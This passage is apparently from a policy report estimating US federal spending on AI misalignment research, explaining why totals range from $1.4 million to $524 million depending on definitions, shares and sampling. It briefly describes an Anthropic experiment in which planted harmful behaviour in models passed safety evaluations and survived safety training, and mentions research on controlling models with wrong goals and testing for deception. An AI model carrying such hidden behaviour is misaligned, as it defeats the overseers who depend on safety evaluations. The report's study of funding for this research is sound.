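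A new programme called AI Forge could raise the federal figures noticeably. According to Manifund, DARPA and NSF run it jointly with help from CAISI, and it funds university research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. Its partners and subjects match the programme that the AI Action Plan recommended in 2025, so estimates should no longer enter zero for that programme. Abstracts for the second cycle were due on November 6, 2026, and awards are about $1.5 million each for one year, so most of that money will probably count towards fiscal year 2027. Manifund doesn't give the number of awards or the total budget. Ten awards would total about $15 million, roughly as much as all the named civilian programmes in the middle count for 2026. A single award for research on controlling models with the wrong goals would add more to the narrow count than seven grants the size of Niekum's.

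## Why the totals differ by orders of magnitude

Totals for misalignment research can differ several hundredfold even when they are based on the same budget tables and grants, because nearly every estimate multiplies three numbers and people choose very different values for each.

### Three numbers multiplied together

The calculation is

$$T = B \times c \times m$$

where $B$ is the AI research money in the agencies covered, $c$ is the share of it in the chosen research category, and $m$ is the share of that category judged relevant. Suppose an agency spends $800 million on AI research, 2% of that goes to interpretability, and a reader judges a quarter of the interpretability work to be about misalignment. The total is $800 million × 0.02 × 0.25, or $4 million.

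Errors in a product multiply. If each number in the example is twice as high as it should be, the total is eight times too high. Independent errors partly cancel, because some will be too high and others too low. On a logarithmic scale their variances add:

$$\sigma_{\ln T}^2 = \sigma_{\ln B}^2 + \sigma_{\ln c}^2 + \sigma_{\ln m}^2$$

If each number is typically wrong by a factor of two, the total is typically wrong by a factor of $2^{\sqrt{3}}$, or about 3.3.

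The choices of $c$ and $m$ are rarely independent. Someone who sees robustness and interpretability as parts of the misalignment problem will choose a large category and count most of it as relevant. Errors also matter more when the share is small, since an error of one percentage point changes a 2% share by half but a 12.5% share by only 8%.

Leech's formula for academic safety research has the same weakness. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, he calls his confidence interval "vast". He agreed with a commenter that a finer breakdown would be useful, but said the model "already has enough degrees of freedom to make me nervous".

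### From $1.4 million to $524 million

NSF planned to spend $7.5 million a year on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, excluding Open Philanthropy's money. Guessing that a fifth of the programme was about misalignment gives $1.5 million. The 18% share based on the first-round project summaries is a slightly better estimate and gives $1.4 million, or $0.7 million if only the Harvard project counts.

The table starts from $1.4 million and moves to broader totals.

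| What the total covers | Money ($B$) | Category share ($c$) | Relevant share ($m$) | Total | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment projects in Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $7.5m | 100% | 18% | $1.4m | – |
| All interpretability at NSF | $800m | 2% | 100% | $16m | ×12 |
| All trustworthy AI at NSF | $800m | 12.5% | 100% | $100m | ×6 |
| All trustworthy AI across the government | $4,191m | 12.5% | 100% | $524m | ×5 |

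Overall, the total grows about 380-fold, or about 770-fold if counted from the Harvard project alone. One published range for academic safety research is almost as wide, from $220,000 to $64 million a year.

The $100 million figure covers all trustworthy AI, including research on privacy, fairness and robustness, while the $16 million covers only interpretability, so the two don't conflict. Extending an estimate from NSF to the whole government keeps the same category of research but assumes that every other agency spends its AI money the way NSF's computing directorate does.

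The increase from $1.4 million to $16 million is harder to interpret because the two figures differ in both subject and coverage. The lower figure comes from one programme and leaves out misalignment research that NSF funds through its general competitions. Adding the two awards on human preferences, worth about $0.4 million a year, raises it to $1.8 million and reduces the increase from twelvefold to ninefold. If someone read all of NSF's AI abstracts and found that 1% of the money went to misalignment, the lower figure would be $8 million and the increase would be twofold.

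Nobody has done that reading, so the effect of the definition alone is uncertain. NSF spends about 12 times as much on all trustworthy AI as on misalignment research if the narrow total is $8 million, and about 56 times as much if it is $1.8 million.

A larger total doesn't always include everything in the smaller one. The $16 million could leave out the Harvard project, the clearest misalignment project in the programme, because someone sorting the projects might not class it as interpretability.

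### A share stretched beyond its sample

The 12.5% is the midpoint of the 10–15% that the Federation of American Scientists found in NSF's computing directorate for fiscal years 2018 to 2022. That directorate accounts for roughly $430 million of the $800 million, so it contributes about $54 million, or about a tenth, of the $524 million trustworthy AI total. The analysts sampled no other part of the government, and they suggested that future work look at NSF's other directorates and at other agencies.

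Applying 12.5% to the National Science and Technology Council's figures for 2025 spreads the $524 million as follows.

| Agency | AI research, 2025 | 12.5% of it |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | $1,265m | $158m |
| NSF | $890m | $111m |
| Defense Department, including DARPA | $855m | $107m |
| Department of Energy, including its nuclear security agency | $646m | $81m |
| All others | $536m | $67m |

NIH has the largest amount, but it funds AI mainly for medicine, and nobody has measured how much of that work is on trustworthy AI. The "others" include the Department of Agriculture, whose $14 million would be ten times the $1.4 million at the bottom of the chain. The government-wide total would be $111 million if agencies other than NSF spent nothing on trustworthy AI, and $276 million if they spent 5% of their AI money on it.

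The share could also be above 12.5% at some agencies. Three medium-sized DARPA programmes on robustness and security would cost about $63 million a year, or 19% of the agency's spending on core AI research.

Research papers give some reason to think that 12.5% is too high for the government as a whole. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, trained a model to find AI safety papers under what ETO calls a "very broad definition". *The state of global AI safety research* lists data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and the detection of unfamiliar inputs among the subjects found. This range of subjects is close to the Federation's idea of trustworthy AI, but ETO's updated analysis, *Still a drop in the bucket*, puts safety at only about 2% of AI research.

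At 2%, the government-wide total would be $84 million instead of $524 million. The two shares are not strictly comparable, because ETO counted papers from around the world and the Federation estimated dollars in one part of one agency. But much of the AI literature applies AI to other fields, as does much of the AI research at NIH and the Department of Energy. The federal portfolio may well therefore resemble the world's papers more than it does a computing directorate's grants.

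### Which disagreements matter most

The next table ranks the sources of disagreement by how many times larger the highest estimate is than the lowest.

| Source of disagreement | Highest ÷ lowest | Comparison | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which research counts | 12–56 | Misalignment or all trustworthy AI, at NSF | Choose a question |
| Share at unsampled agencies | About 5 | 0% or 12.5% outside NSF | Sample their awards |
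| Named programmes or all awards | 4–6 | $20m or $80–120m for trustworthy AI at NSF | Read ordinary grants |
| Sampling error | 1.8–4.8 | 95% intervals for trustworthy AI and interpretability | Read more grants |
| Awards a search misses | About 2 | Recall of 50% or 100% | Measure recall |
| Which official AI total | 1.8 | Core AI alone or with the crosscut, 2025 | State the choice |
| Obligations or outlays | 1.7 | NSF graduate fellowships, 2025 | State the choice |
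| Private money | 1.3 | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Subtract it |

The sampling figures assume that the Federation's sample contained 300 AI grants of equal size. The interval for trustworthy AI as a whole is 9.2% to 16.7%, or $74 million to $134 million at NSF. The interval for interpretability is 0.9% to 4.3%, which is much wider in relative terms. Sampling error in a small category can therefore matter as much as guessing the share at other agencies.

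Search errors can also be larger than those in the table. The 50% recall comes from an invented example. When Bateyko and Levy searched summaries of funding notices, they found only 17% of the relevant ones, and an uncorrected total at that recall would be too low by a factor of six. Accounting choices can change a single award's figure for one year by a factor of four, but most of the difference evens out across many awards.

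Even so, the choice of which research to count changes an estimate more than the last four rows combined. If those rows all pushed an estimate the same way, they would change it by a factor of about eight, which is less than the lowest figure for that choice. Better data can't settle which research to count, because that depends on what someone wants to know.

Even a narrow count requires deciding how much security research is relevant to misalignment. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives arguments for both a low and a high share. It separates misalignment from sabotage by an adversary, because misalignment can emerge in training without one and may get worse as models become more capable. This distinction is a good reason to exclude security research from the narrow count.

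CNAS also points out that many of the same tools detect and reduce both problems, and that a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one. It describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers planted harmful behaviour in models. The models passed standard safety evaluations and kept the behaviour through safety training. The same experiment could appear in a proposal about saboteurs or one about hidden goals.

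Suppose DARPA spent $21 million a year on detecting planted behaviour. Someone who classified the work by its stated aim would add none of that to the narrow count, while someone who judged half the work useful against misalignment would add $10.5 million, more than seven times the $1.4 million from Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

### Why averaging the totals doesn't help

The estimates of $1.4 million and $524 million shouldn't be averaged, because one covers a much narrower category than the other. The ordinary average is $263 million, which is about half of the high estimate and would barely change if the low one were zero. The geometric mean, which suits numbers of very different sizes, is $27 million. Neither is an estimate of spending on misalignment research, interpretability or trustworthy AI.

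Averaging estimates makes sense when they are of the same thing. If two people read the same 11 project summaries and arrive at $0.7 million and $1.4 million, about $1 million is a reasonable compromise.

For a reader who is unsure which research will help but wants a single figure, the better method is to weight each kind of research by its expected usefulness. For example, with invented weights, counting the $1.4 million in full, 30% of the $16 million for interpretability and 5% of the other $84 million for trustworthy AI at NSF gives about $10 million. Like Leech's discount, this figure measures how much useful research the money buys, so it shouldn't appear as a spending total.

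### Which count a policy claim needs

Testing the claim that the government neglects alignment requires the narrow count and something to compare it with. The $1.4 million is about 33 cents of every $1,000 spent on federal AI research. The eighth of NSF's AI money that goes to trustworthy AI doesn't rebut the claim, because all of it could fund work on privacy and fairness. But if the complaint is that the government funds too little research that would *help* with misalignment, the middle count is a better starting point, because the narrow count leaves out the shared tools that CNAS describes.

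A low total doesn't by itself prove neglect, since there might be little research worth funding. In *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, respondents classed a research area as tractable if $10 million over two years would bring substantial improvements. That is $5 million a year, more than three times the $1.4 million, so a narrow count would show whether the government had funded even one such area. In a broad count for NSF, $5 million would be too small to distinguish from sampling error. The survey also recommends larger, long-term investments in areas such as supply chain security, but most of that money would belong in a broad count.

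Claims about understanding AI are closer to the middle count. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that America is "underinvesting in the science of AI", meaning research on how models work and on testing and securing them. It notes that a national commission called for $32 billion a year of non-defence AI research by fiscal year 2026, and that the government has spent about a tenth of that. It also cites an estimate that the private sector invests roughly $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power and data.

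Both comparisons concern AI research in general. The commission wanted funding to double each year from $16 billion in 2025, according to CSIS, but Congress could have met that target by funding only medical and agricultural AI. The computing resource also supports many subjects. The project that Frazier and Rozenshtein single out studies the cybersecurity of AI coding assistants, which belongs in a broad count. The estimate of $16 million for interpretability at NSF would support their argument more directly.

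What a spending target requires also depends on which research is counted. The table shows how far NSF is from the 5–10% that Kraprayoon suggests for "assurance and security", using each of the three counts as the definition of that phrase.

| Count | Estimated share of NSF's AI money | Increase needed to reach 5–10% |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 10–15% | None |
| Middle | 2–8% | None to fivefold |
| Narrow | About 0.2% in known awards | More than twentyfold |

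None of the counts matches the memo exactly. The memo's priorities include testing models for deception, which fits the narrow count. They also include protecting AI hardware and model weights from theft, which might not fit even the Federation's categories for trustworthy AI. An agency could claim to have met the target without funding anything new, so a target like this needs a list of qualifying research.

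Any of the counts can support the claim that funding has grown, provided that the estimator uses the same count every year and measures the safety share each time. In ETO's figures, the number of safety papers roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, growing by 312%, but safety remained about 2% of AI research because the whole field was growing.

Multiplying the official AI total by a fixed share can't show whether agencies have changed their priorities. At 12.5%, the estimate of federal spending on trustworthy AI rises from $489 million in 2024 to $524 million in 2025 only because the AI total rose by 7%. Using the 2024 total from the older supplement lowers the 2024 estimate to $372 million and raises the growth to 41%, most of which comes from agencies revising their figures.

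Counting only named programmes can instead make the total too low. A tally based on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems would show misalignment funding starting in 2023 and ending after the programme's second round, even though NSF continued to fund such work through its general competitions.

The problem could soon get worse. In July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). If agencies added that money to their AI totals, an estimator using a fixed 12.5% share would report another $625 million for trustworthy AI, even if the entire $5 billion went to using AI in laboratories.
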